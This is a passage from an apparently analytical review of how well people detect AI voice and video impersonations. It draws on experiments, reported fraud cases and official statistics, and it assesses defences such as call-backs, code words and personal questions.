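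The game repeated an earlier one, which Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) described in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*. The d′ and c values here come from the overall percentages, so they are approximate:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| AI systems | 13 | 138 |
| Fakes called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |
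| d′ | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes but have come to distrust genuine speech. The signal detection figures suggest that players also became worse at telling fakes from genuine speech, as one would expect when the fakes improve. If players had kept their old skill and only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as accusing more genuine speakers. With the 2021 d′ and a false alarm rate of 35.9%, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%.

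It is also uncertain whether attitudes changed. The two games used genuine clips from different collections, and the newer clips may have sounded odder. The 2026 players also had less practice, about 20 rounds each compared with 32. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners wrongly called the same genuine recordings fake twice as often when they were mixed with better fakes, so false accusations could have risen between 2021 and 2026 without anyone becoming more cynical.

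Doubting a third of genuine clips is also less strange in a game where half the clips are fake than in daily life. Outside such a game, people seldom think of AI unless prompted, as Zhu and Molnar's readers showed.

Practice helped within the game. Players in 2026 were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 were right 71.0% of the time. Accuracy stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Only 136 players were left by round 50, and part of the rise could come from weaker players leaving earlier. The 2021 analysis is less affected by this because it included only people who played at least 20 rounds. Their accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80% in the next ten, and then also levelled off.

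### Telling learning from suspicion

Suppose a listener catches 60% of fakes and wrongly doubts 30% of genuine callers before a training course, and catches 75% of fakes after it. Whether she has learned anything depends on the number that course organisers are less likely to advertise:

| | Fakes called fake | Genuine callers called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 60% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
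| After, if she has only become more suspicious | 75% | 46% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| After, if she has learned to hear the difference | 75% | 30% | 1.2 | −0.1 |

Lowering her threshold for saying "fake" is enough to produce the second row, so she could have got the same result without the course by deciding to be warier.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested brief training in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged whether sentences came from a human or from AI, listened for about 12 minutes to stories labelled "human" or "AI", and then judged new sentences. The training and both tests used the same voices, those of three speakers and their clones. For the better clones, d′, which measures how well listeners told human from AI, rose from 0.27 to 0.34, a change that could easily be due to chance. The criterion shifted by about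 one standard deviation, a large effect, as listeners became much readier to answer "AI".

Yang and colleagues point out that two-thirds of the training clips were AI, so listeners may have learned the proportion. However, brain recordings showed no difference between the responses to human and AI speech before the training and clear differences afterwards, beginning about 55 milliseconds into the response. As with the clones that Roswandowitz and colleagues played to listeners in a scanner, the brain can apparently register a difference that the listener can't yet use. Longer training might help listeners use it, though nobody has shown that it does.

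### Feedback and examples

Hearing examples without feedback on one's own answers improves detection only slightly. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested 529 people in English and Mandarin, and played half of them five labelled fakes first. The examples raised accuracy, weighted by confidence, by 3.8 percentage points. For people who judged one clip at a time, the area under the curve was 0.738 without the examples and 0.755 with them, equivalent to d′ values of 0.90 and 0.98.

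People also got no better over the 20 clips of the test, and replaying clips didn't help. Nobody told them during the test whether they were right, and people who fail to detect a clone in ordinary life are in roughly the same position.

Hearing a genuine recording for comparison helped people far more than hearing examples of fakes did. When people heard the real speaker and the AI voice say the same sentence, they picked out the fake 85.6% of the time (d′ of about 1.5). A person answering a call that sounds like a relative has no genuine recording of the same words, but remembers the real voice from years of hearing it.

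For video, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 40 clips, told them the right answer after each, and then showed them the same clips in a new order. They did this with two collections of videos, one after the other. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points for the first collection and 8.6 for the second, or 0.54 and 0.70 standard deviations of the individual changes. Hashmi and colleagues note that accuracy and error rates alone cannot separate skill from bias, but their averages allow a rough calculation:

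| Videos | Viewing | Fakes called fake | Genuine videos called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | First | 51% | 24% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| First collection | Second | 61% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Second collection | First | 47% | 28% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second collection | Second | 61% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Viewers caught more fakes without mistaking more genuine people for fakes, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. But they may not have learned a general skill, because they had already been given the answers. Remembering the label of one video in eight would be enough to produce the first gain, and one in five the second. They remembered little, though. They reversed 18% to 20% of their correct answers, and about a third of their second judgments were still wrong. Yet they rated their confidence about 12 points above their accuracy.

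### Lists of telltale signs

Advice on spotting deepfakes is usually a list of things to look at. In *Spotting fakes*, Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025) gave such a list, from the MIT Media Lab, to about half of 391 people before all of them judged 20 short videos. The group with the list was right 60% of the time and the group without it 61%, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. An earlier experiment with the same list also found little difference.

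People did follow the advice. When asked how they had decided, 16% of those with the list mentioned skin in general, compared with 1% of the others. Mentions of body movement fell from 25% to 6%, and mentions of the voice from 11% to under 1%. This may not matter for videos of strangers, and Holmes and colleagues consider body language a poor clue because most deepfakes alter only the face. But a wife, unlike a stranger, knows her husband's voice and gestures, so a list that leads her to inspect his forehead instead could make her worse at the task, though no experiment has tested this.

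Training people to look for specific signs works better when it includes practice and matches the software that made the fakes. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained 524 people to spot AI-generated photographs of faces, using short videos and practice questions with explanations. Some learned signs common to five image generators, and others learned the signs of the one generator they would be tested on. On single images from GPT-5, the general course raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and the generator-specific course raised it by 11.9. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general course lowered accuracy by 6.8 points, while the generator-specific course raised it by 8.0.

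The general course also made people more likely to call real photographs fake for three of the five generators. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, an experiment with 184 people, found the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points after a short session, but people became worse at recognising real faces as real.

Five months after Guo, Jia and colleagues trained them, 342 people took the test again, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. The skill may still become less useful over time, because new programs leave different traces and a mother who gets a suspicious picture doesn't know which program made it.

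Evidence on teaching people to listen for signs in voices is more limited. Sun and colleagues describe a short course by Bhalli and colleagues that taught undergraduates about pitch, pauses, audible breaths and the small bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". Afterwards, the students were unsure less often and correctly judged more of the clips they had been unsure about before. This doesn't show how much better they became overall, because d′ also depends on the clips they were already sure about.

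### The cost of a warning

The Tom Cruise experiment by Lewis and colleagues suggested that a warning gives people a reason to look for fakes but no new way to find them. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites other evidence that warnings can make people more likely to call a genuine clip fake without improving their ability to spot deepfakes.

According to Holmes and colleagues' review of earlier work, neither explaining the dangers of deepfakes nor paying people for correct answers improved detection, which suggests that people lack skill rather than motivation.

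The invented listener above shows how a warning could harm a family. If one call in 1,000 is fake, moving from the first row of that table to the second raises her chance of catching it by 15 percentage points, but also leads her to doubt roughly 160 more genuine calls. Each of those calls comes from a real person, like the friends and relatives whom judges mistook for AI in the chats that Shi and colleagues arranged.

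More suspicion can still be the right response for someone criminals are targeting, but it is not the same as being able to hear the difference between a real voice and a fake.

### Everyday contact with AI

Two studies give mixed evidence on whether exposure alone teaches people to recognise fakes. In the scam-call experiment by Heiding and colleagues, frequent AI users were no better than others at spotting AI callers, but Nas and de Kleijn found that people who spent more time on social media were better at spotting deepfake videos.

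These results don't necessarily conflict. Using a chatbot gives people little practice with cloned voices, but on social media they see many altered videos, sometimes with comments pointing out the fake. The Leiden result is a correlation, though. People who spend hours on social media also see more of the celebrities in the clips, and participants who knew the celebrity gave better answers in that experiment. In the voice game, computing expertise had a small effect at best. Players who gave their computing skills the top rating scored about four points higher than everyone else in 2026, but such skills made no difference in 2021.

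### Practising on someone you know

None of these training experiments used the voices or faces of people the participants knew personally. Yang and colleagues made sure that none of their listeners had met the speakers, and software invented the faces in the image experiments. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, address the question indirectly by testing people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Without training, these people identified 41% of the invented faces as fake, compared with about 30% for others. Five minutes of training helped both groups by a similar amount.

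The experiment by Shi and colleagues came closest to practice on a known person, because judges were told after every chat whether they had been talking to their friend or an AI copy. But the researchers were comparing versions of the AI and did not measure whether the judges improved.

A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could record pairs of relatives, clone one voice from each pair, and divide the other relatives into three groups of listeners. One group would practise, with feedback, on genuine and cloned clips of their own relative, another would practise on clips of a stranger, and a third would not practise. Everyone would then judge new clips over a phone line. Some of the genuine clips should be recorded when the relative is tired, hoarse or upset, because a newly suspicious listener would be most likely to reject those.

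If practice teaches people the general flaws of clones, d′ should rise in both trained groups. A rise only in the first group would mean that people had learned how their relative's clone differs from the relative. If c moved towards "fake" but d′ did not change, practice would only have made people more suspicious. Practice could also make detection worse if hearing the clone repeatedly led people to accept a wider range of sounds as their relative's voice.

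The test would need enough families to supply roughly 50 listeners in each group to detect an average gain of 0.3 in d′. With 20 genuine and 20 cloned clips each, the margin of error on one listener's d′ is about 0.8 either way. A second test some months later, with clones from newer software, would show whether the practice still helped.

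## What the fraud cases show

When criminals pose as someone's daughter or boss, they test whether that person can detect an impersonation under fear or time pressure that few researchers could ethically create. In the best-known cases, people who believed the impostor learned the truth by reaching the real person, usually after paying, rather than by noticing a flaw in the voice. But journalists hear about few of the calls that fail, and in the family cases the only evidence that the caller used AI is usually the victim's belief.

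### Parents who heard their child

In May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, and told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. She then heard what sounded like her daughter having a panic attack and saying she was scared, until the caller cut the voice off. Over the next five hours, Del Mastro wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places on the man's orders, then went to a grocery store where he had said she would find her daughter. When her daughter wasn't there, Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work the whole time (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*).

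The deception lasted five hours, but Del Mastro seems to have heard the voice for only moments, so she had little to judge it by. According to Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026), the caller had also asked early in the call whether her daughter was prone to panic attacks. After that question, a mother would probably attribute anything strange in the voice to panic.

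Jennifer DeStefano, of Scottsdale, Arizona, told a Senate subcommittee in June 2023 about a similar call, which Gizmodo dates to 20 January of that year. Her 15-year-old daughter was away from home, and DeStefano heard what sounded like her crying on the line. According to Inside Edition's *Mom Testifies AI Kidnapping Scam Used Her Daughter’s Voice* (2023), a man demanded $1 million and later $50,000, but DeStefano reached her daughter before paying. "It was 100% her," she said of the voice in *Scottsdale mom testifies about ‘terrorizing’ AI scam*. "I never questioned it."

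According to DeStefano's written testimony, another mother at the dance studio where she took the call rang the emergency services, who suggested it was an AI scam. DeStefano still believed the call was real, because the sobs as well as the voice had sounded like her daughter's. Experiments usually warn people before they hear anything, but DeStefano was warned after she had decided the voice was her daughter's, so the warning had to change her mind.

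Sharon Brightwell, who lives near Tampa, Florida, lost $15,000 in July 2025. She heard what she believed was her daughter crying and saying that she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A man posing as a lawyer then asked for bail in cash, which Brightwell gave to a driver who came to her house. "I know my daughter's cry," she said, according to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*. Her grandson was with her and panicked too, until his mother texted him. It isn't clear that he heard the voice himself, so he may have been reacting to his grandmother's fear.

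Accounts of the call to Brightwell differ on whether it appeared to come from her daughter's number. The Independent reports that it did, but in Fox 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the caller said she was using a different number because the authorities had taken her phone. If Fox 13's account is right, the voice and the story persuaded Brightwell without her daughter's name on the screen.

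The lawyer Matthew Ferraro (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro*, told a Senate committee about the earliest family case he knew of, from February 2020. A Pennsylvania attorney nearly wired $9,000 in bail for his "son" and stopped only when his real son phoned. Some callers now seem to use video as well. WAND's *Mom warns of AI FaceTime scam after voice clone poses as daughter* reports that a mother in Jacksonville, Florida, received a FaceTime call that looked and sounded as if it came from her daughter.

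A listener can notice a flaw in a fake voice and still take it for the real person's. A man quoted in TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* (2026) answered a call from someone who sounded like his wife and said she had forgotten her wallet and needed a credit card to pay for gas. His real wife was at home with him, and she drives an electric car. Unlike most listeners, he could say what sounded wrong, a "weird cadence", but he still thought the voice was hers. He said he would have believed the call if she hadn't been there and the request hadn't been about gas.

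### Bosses, colleagues and ministers

The head of a British energy firm that lost $243,000 in 2019 thought he recognised his German boss's slight accent and the melody of his voice, according to the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. The caller asked for an urgent payment to a supplier in Hungary. The victim paid, but became suspicious when the caller asked for more money, because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. In an email published by The Washington Post, he later said that the fake boss rang while he was on the phone to the real one.

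The largest of these frauds targeted the British engineering firm Arup in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and then sent them HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). Ferraro told the Senate committee that the employee sent the money in 15 transactions, supposedly for a secret project. Arshad recounts that the employee had first suspected phishing but dropped the idea because the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues. The employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

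This case is the clearest evidence that a video call can remove a justified doubt. The employee lost his suspicion by doing what a cautious person might do, looking at the other people's faces. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the footage in advance and hardly interacted with him. The call therefore didn't test whether a live face swap could fool someone in a conversation, and asking any of the supposed colleagues a question might have exposed the fraud.

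Three other companies publicised attempts that failed in 2024:

- At Ferrari, an executive received messages and then a call from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that the voice had the right southern Italian accent but a faint mechanical quality. The executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.
- At the advertising group WPP, criminals set up a Microsoft Teams meeting in the name of the chief executive, Mark Read. According to The Guardian, they used a voice clone and YouTube footage of one executive while posing as Read in the chat window.
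- At the password manager LastPass, an employee received calls, texts and a voicemail on WhatsApp from a fake chief executive. The company said that the employee ignored them because of the unusual channel and the pressure to act quickly.

Only the Ferrari executive is known to have heard something wrong with the voice, and he asked a personal question to check before deciding. The next section explains why that worked.

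Politicians' voices are easy to copy because so many recordings are public. In February 2025, criminals phoned prominent Italian businesspeople using an imitation of the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced and froze. He told reporters it had all seemed real. Crosetto made the fraud public after some of the businesspeople contacted him.

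In the summer of 2025, someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sent texts and AI-generated voicemails to at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable. Officials said the attempts failed. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists public warnings from May and December 2025 about impersonation of senior officials, so the practice evidently continued.

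People in these calls had often met the person imitated, but few knew the voice from years of everyday conversation. An executive may hear the chief executive mostly in meetings, and a businessman may know a minister largely from television. The cases are therefore more like the experiments with lecturers and celebrities than those with partners.

### What ended each deception

The table sets out what the target heard, whether they doubted it and how they found out.

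| Case | Person imitated | Channel and length | Doubt during contact | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy firm, 2019 | Boss | Several phone calls | Yes, after the first payment | Spoke to the real boss |
| Pennsylvania father, 2020 | Son | Phone | None reported | Son phoned before he paid |
| DeStefano, 2023 | Daughter | Phone, a few minutes | None | Reached her daughter before paying |
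| Arup, 2024 | Finance chief and colleagues | Messages and a video call | Yes, but the video call removed it | Checked with head office after paying |
| Ferrari, 2024 | Chief executive | Messages and a phone call | Yes, about the voice | Asked a personal question |
| WPP, 2024 | Chief executive and a colleague | Messages and an online meeting | Yes | Did not comply |
| LastPass, 2024 | Chief executive | Calls, texts and voicemail | Yes, about the channel and urgency | Ignored and reported it |
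| Moratti, 2025 | Defence minister | Phone | None reported | Fraud emerged after he paid |
| Brightwell, 2025 | Daughter | Phone, part of a day | None | Daughter texted after she paid |
| Rubio, 2025 | Secretary of state | Texts and voicemail | Not reported | Attempts failed |
| Del Mastro, 2026 | Daughter | Phone, about five hours | None reported | Phoned her daughter after paying |
| Husband quoted by TechRadar, 2026 | Wife | Phone | Yes | Wife was in the room |

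Seven of these people believed the impostor long enough to pay or nearly pay, and five had sent money before they learned of the fraud. Six learned the truth through contact with the real person or their office. Moratti's case came to light similarly, when other targets contacted the minister. None of the seven is known to have discovered the fraud through a flaw in the voice or face. In two of the four cases involving parents, the truth emerged because the child happened to get in touch, rather than through the parent's own checking.

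The count partly follows from how the seven were defined, because someone who hears a flaw at once and hangs up never believes the impostor and so can't be among them. Few such people call a newspaper. Companies publicise failed attempts against them more readily than families do, perhaps because the story makes their staff look careful. This may be why the failures in the table come mainly from workplaces.

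If people who are deceived by a cloned call are more likely to report it than people who detect it, published cases will make impersonation look more successful than it is. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 parents receive a cloned call and 900 detect it. If 1% of those who detect it and 10% of those who believe it tell a reporter, the press hears from nine parents who detected the clone and ten who didn't. More than half of the published cases would be successful deceptions, though only 10% of the calls succeeded.

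The cases therefore provide almost no evidence of how often relatives detect a clone, but they are better evidence of what happens once a relative has been convinced. Del Mastro had five hours to change her mind and Brightwell had a trip to the bank, but neither is known to have started to doubt the voice. If the first few seconds are convincing, time alone doesn't seem to help much, because the caller rarely lets the target hear the voice again. The target can get new evidence by calling the real person.

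### Was it really a clone?

A victim's statement that "it sounded exactly like her" is good evidence of what the victim believed, but poor evidence of whether the caller used a voice clone or an actor. A parent who has just paid $15,000 would almost certainly say that the voice sounded right in either case, since otherwise she would not have paid. The ratio introduced earlier for claims of recognition, here comparing a clone with an actor, is therefore close to 1, so the statement barely helps to tell which was used.

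Family emergency scams also worked long before criminals could easily clone a private person's voice. The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2018 that people had lost $41 million in a year to callers posing as relatives or friends. A caller can sob "Grandma, it's me" and wait for the listener to say a grandchild's name.

The Pennsylvania call of 2020 probably belongs with these older scams. Even the clones that Wenger and colleagues made from clean recordings in 2021 seldom fooled strangers, so a criminal a year earlier would have needed a much better clone to convince a father. The father, an attorney, thought he had heard a clone, but a good actor, a frightening story and a son of about the right age may have been enough.

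Clones are more plausible in the 2025 and 2026 cases. Arshad cites a March 2025 Consumer Reports assessment that found four of six popular cloning products let researchers easily copy a voice from publicly available audio. Users only had to tick a box to confirm they had the right to do this. An actor might also struggle to pass as someone's daughter, though the housemates in Foulkes and Barron's study mistook outsiders for friends over the phone. The experiments can't settle which explanation fits a particular call.

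Fox 13 reported that detectives in Brightwell's case had not publicly confirmed the use of AI. Her daughter, April Munroe, wrote that the clone had sounded exactly like her, but she was in another suburb at the time of the call. A recording could have shown whether AI was used. The husband quoted by TechRadar wished he had recorded his call. He guessed that he had been talking to a person using a voice filter, because he thought the replies came too quickly for AI. That would be voice conversion, which is still an AI impersonation.

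Official records can present a victim's belief as fact. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the Brightwell case as harm caused by AI because news articles describe it that way. In the Congressional Record (2023), a senator tells colleagues, without expressing doubt, that scammers used AI to clone the voice of DeStefano's daughter. Such entries rest largely on newspaper reports, so they do not confirm that a voice was cloned.

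Stronger evidence comes from organisations that kept records. Arup confirmed that criminals had used fake voices and images. LastPass had the messages and a voicemail to examine. The staged scam calls in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* certainly used voice clones, because the researchers made the clones. Those calls persuaded friends and relatives.

Forensic analysts confirmed the use of AI in a Maryland criminal case, though nobody stole any money. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He was temporarily removed from the school and received threats. In April, police announced that the recording contained AI-generated content and charged the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, who later accepted a conviction without admitting guilt. By then the recording had circulated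 for three months, including among colleagues who knew Eiswert's real voice. Some of them may have recognised it as a fake, but clearing him required forensic analysis.

These confirmed cases make it reasonable to believe that a clone can deceive people who know the speaker. They are weaker evidence that a clone of a child's voice can deceive a parent. Executives and principals speak in public or to large groups, but few recordings capture a private person sounding terrified, which is what the clone would have to imitate.

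### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, known as IC3, collects reports of online crime from the public. For 2025 it gave a figure for AI-related crime for the first time, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes. The total was 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Impersonations of relatives and colleagues account for only a small part:

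| Type of complaint | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise, such as false payment orders from a boss | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud, including family emergency scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

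The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a loved one in trouble, at just over $5 million. That is less than 1% of its total for AI-related losses and about an eighth of the $41 million that the FTC reported for impostors posing as relatives or friends in 2018. The two agencies collect reports differently, so the gap doesn't mean that such scams have become rarer. The $5 million may also exclude fake kidnappings, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type and classes threats of physical harm as extortion.

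The FBI counts a complaint as "AI-related" if it refers to AI. The total therefore includes complaints from people who wrongly blame a clone for an actor's performance, and leaves out those from people who never suspect the clone that fooled them. The FBI acknowledges that many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI may be involved. The breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so the table's figures for each category may be too low. There are so few complaints about false payment orders that a single fraud the size of Arup's could nearly double the losses reported for them.

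The FTC's figures cover all impostor scams and don't separate out those that used AI. Quartz (2026) reports that Americans lost a record $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. About a million people reported one. Roughly four in five of them lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700. Dividing $3.5 billion among the roughly 200,000 people who lost money gives an average of $17,500, or 25 times the median, so a small number of very large losses make up most of the total.

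The "four in five lost nothing" figure is not a detection rate. Most of these impostors posed as banks, companies or government agencies, whose employees' voices people don't usually know, and many people presumably dismissed them without hearing a voice. The figure also leaves out anyone who ignored an obvious fake and didn't report it.

Surveys reach people who never complain to an agency, but they depend just as heavily on what victims noticed. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that scammers took about $68 billion from 15 million American adults in 2025 and that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. If each person had been scammed once, that would be about 1.8 million AI scams, or 80 for every AI-related complaint to the FBI. Ferraro cites a survey by Hiya, a company that sells protection against unwanted calls, in which 26% of British residents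 said they had received a deepfake voice call in the previous year. Such estimates could be far too low if people missed deepfakes and never learned of them, or far too high if people took human callers for AI, as listeners in the scam-call experiment by Heiding and colleagues often did.

Estimates of how much goes unreported disagree as well. The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the $21 billion that Americans reported in 2025, or roughly $150 billion to $525 billion. Gallup's $68 billion is only about three times the reported figure, though it covers only individuals, while the reported figure, from the FBI, also includes businesses. Neither estimate shows how many victims heard a copy of someone they knew. To find out, an agency would have to ask victims which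 person the caller imitated, how well they knew that person, whether they doubted the voice, and whether a recording exists.

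## Code words, call-backs and questions only the real person can answer

A father who can't tell whether he is hearing his daughter or a clone can use checks that an impostor could not pass just by copying her voice perfectly. He can ring her own number, ask for a word the family agreed on, ask about something they did together, or ring her flatmate.

### Calling back

The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* advises people who get a call from a relative in trouble to hang up, or promise to call straight back, and then dial a number they know is right. This defeats caller ID spoofing because the new call goes to the phone that really has the relative's number. To answer it, an impostor would need to have that phone, or to have persuaded the phone company to move the number to another SIM card. The person calling back should use the number saved in their contacts, since returning a call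 from an unfamiliar number would reach the scammer again.

Impostors often explain an unfamiliar number by saying they lost their phone or the police took it. Calling the person's usual number anyway tests that story. In one account of the Brightwell case, the caller said the authorities had her phone, but the real daughter could still text the family that day. For messages from a new number or app, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) recommends confirming the change through a channel already known to be genuine or through someone trustworthy.

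Call-backs fail when the real person doesn't pick up. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 for *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025). Many already checked suspicious stories by contacting relatives, but some pointed out that this wouldn't help if they couldn't get through right away. A scammer who has seen a daughter's holiday posts could call her parents while she is on a plane.

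A caller can also try to prevent the target from checking. The man who called Deborah Del Mastro asked whether anyone was with her and told her not to speak, according to Arshad. Someone in that position may still be able to text the relative without ending the call.

No known trial has measured how well call-backs work in families. The best evidence is the fraud cases, in which contact with the real person ended most of the deceptions. Google's account recovery system offers an indirect comparison between call-backs and personal questions. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015) found that codes sent by text message worked for over 80% of the people who had lost access to an account, while 40% of English-speaking users in the US couldn't recall the answers to their own security questions. Like a call-back, a texted code depends on who holds the phone,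 not on memory. Neither figure measures how often the check stops an impostor.

### Code words

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no other immediate defence against an AI clone of a relative.

An impostor is unlikely to guess a well-chosen word, because a caller gets only a try or two before the listener becomes suspicious. If the family picked at random from 2,000 common words, an impostor with two guesses would succeed once in 1,000 calls. A security executive quoted by CBS News recommends a phrase of at least four words. On the phone, the extra words mainly give a frightened person more to forget, though they make sense for a password that software can attack millions of times. His advice to avoid street names, towns and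 anything else people can look up is more useful, since families rarely choose at random.

A code word is more likely to be stolen than guessed. If someone types it into the family group chat, anyone who steals a copy of the chat will have it. One reader of the FTC (2023) alert on voice cloning suggested putting the code word at the start of every call and text and in the subject line of every email, which would reveal it to anyone who broke into an inbox. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit organisation, recommends never sharing the word online. An impostor could also get the word by calling a son, posing as his mother and asking him to remind her of it. Whoever receives a call should therefore ask for the word and never supply it, and the family should replace it after each use.

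Nobody appears to have tested whether relatives remember a code word in an emergency. The nearest evidence is on security questions, where people forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. In the earlier example of 100,000 calls, 100 urgent requests for money were fake and about 500 were genuine. If one in five of the genuine callers forgot the code word, about 100 of them would fail the check along with the 100 impostors, so a caller who failed would be about as likely to be a relative as a criminal. It is therefore better to call the relative back than to refuse help when a caller doesn't know the code word. A fraud researcher quoted by AARP, the American organisation for older people, suggests that people who worry about forgetting a code word use a family story instead.

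The listener also has to remember to ask. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* quotes testimony from Jennifer DeStefano, who said that people had probably never stopped a loved one in despair to check their identity.

Some families use code words. Many of the people LaRubbio and colleagues spoke to already had one. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people, describes a family that adopted them after fake emergency calls targeted older people the family knew. A grandmother who commented on the FTC's alert wrote that callers now hang up when she asks for her grandsons' code sentence. But those callers may have been trying "Grandma, it's me" on one number after another, and might have hung up at any question. Someone who had cloned a particular grandson's voice would have more reason to stay on the line and invent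 an excuse.

Phones could store a shared secret so that relatives don't have to remember one. *CallShield* (2026) describes a system in which relatives' phones share a secret key in advance. During a call, the caller's phone sends a short code calculated from the key, which proves that it holds the key without revealing it. This identifies the phone and not the person, so a thief using a daughter's unlocked phone would pass the check, and the daughter would fail it if she called from a borrowed phone.

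### Questions about shared memories

The FTC suggests asking something that only the real person would know, such as what kind of dog they have or where they spent last Thanksgiving. Many families have posted photographs that show both. An impostor who has read the family's messages may know much more, and AI imitations with access to a message archive can search it during a conversation.

Acquaintances, and even people guessing common answers, can sometimes answer someone's security questions. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) had people answer the password-reset questions used by four large webmail providers, then asked their acquaintances to guess the answers. Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with their password guessed 17% correctly. Trying the five most popular answers given by other participants succeeded 13% of the time, partly because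 the participants lived in the same area. Dark Reading's *Study* reports that trusted partners did better, guessing 28% of the answers for Hotmail accounts.

Using Google's records of hundreds of millions of answers to secret questions, Bursztein and Caron (2015) calculated in *New Research* that a single guess of "pizza" would match an English-speaking user's favourite food 19.7% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*, 74% of users answered the same question correctly after a month but only 47% after a year, partly because tastes change. Answers that were hard to guess were also hard to remember, and only 22% of users recalled their library card number.

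A relative can ask better security questions than a website, which has to match typed text against an answer stored years ago. The relative can invent a question on the spot, accept a loosely worded answer and ask a follow-up. The question about a book recommendation stopped the Ferrari impostor because the answer was recent, few people knew it, and he had to produce it immediately. A question with a false premise can work too. A man who commented on the FTC's alert asked his caller when they had last spoken to Grandma, who was dead, and the caller said two weeks ago.

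Asking several questions helps if the listener doesn't insist on a perfect score. The results of Schechter and colleagues allow a rough calculation in which the real person answers each question correctly 80% of the time and an untrusted acquaintance 17% of the time:

| Rule for accepting the caller | Real person passes | Acquaintance passes |
|---|---|---|
| One question, answered correctly | 80% | 17% |
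| At least two of three correct | 90% | 8% |
| All three correct | 51% | 0.5% |

Even one mediocre question separates the real person from an impostor with a d′ of about 1.8, compared with roughly 0.7 for strangers who listened to clones in Barrington and colleagues' experiments. Asking three questions and accepting anyone who gets at least two right raises d′ to about 2.7. This calculation assumes that knowing one answer doesn't make knowing the next more likely, but an impostor with a stolen message archive might know all three. The best questions are therefore about things the family never wrote down, such as what somebody spilled at dinner.

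### Asking somebody else

The FTC also advises calling another relative or friend, even if the caller has asked for secrecy, and especially if the person supposedly in trouble can't be reached. One older woman in the focus groups planned to ask the caller who else in the family knew, and then call that person herself. A relative or friend contacted this way hasn't heard the frightened voice and may know where the supposed victim is.

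Scammers often supply their own second person, such as a fake lawyer or police officer, so the person called has to choose whom to ask and dial the number themselves. The check fails when the chosen relative knows no more than the target or also panics, as Sharon Brightwell's grandson did. The evidence for it is anecdotal. Employers can make the check compulsory by requiring a second employee to confirm large payments through the company directory. Staff are then spared the embarrassment of doubting the boss, because they have to make the call whoever asks.

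### Asking the caller to do something

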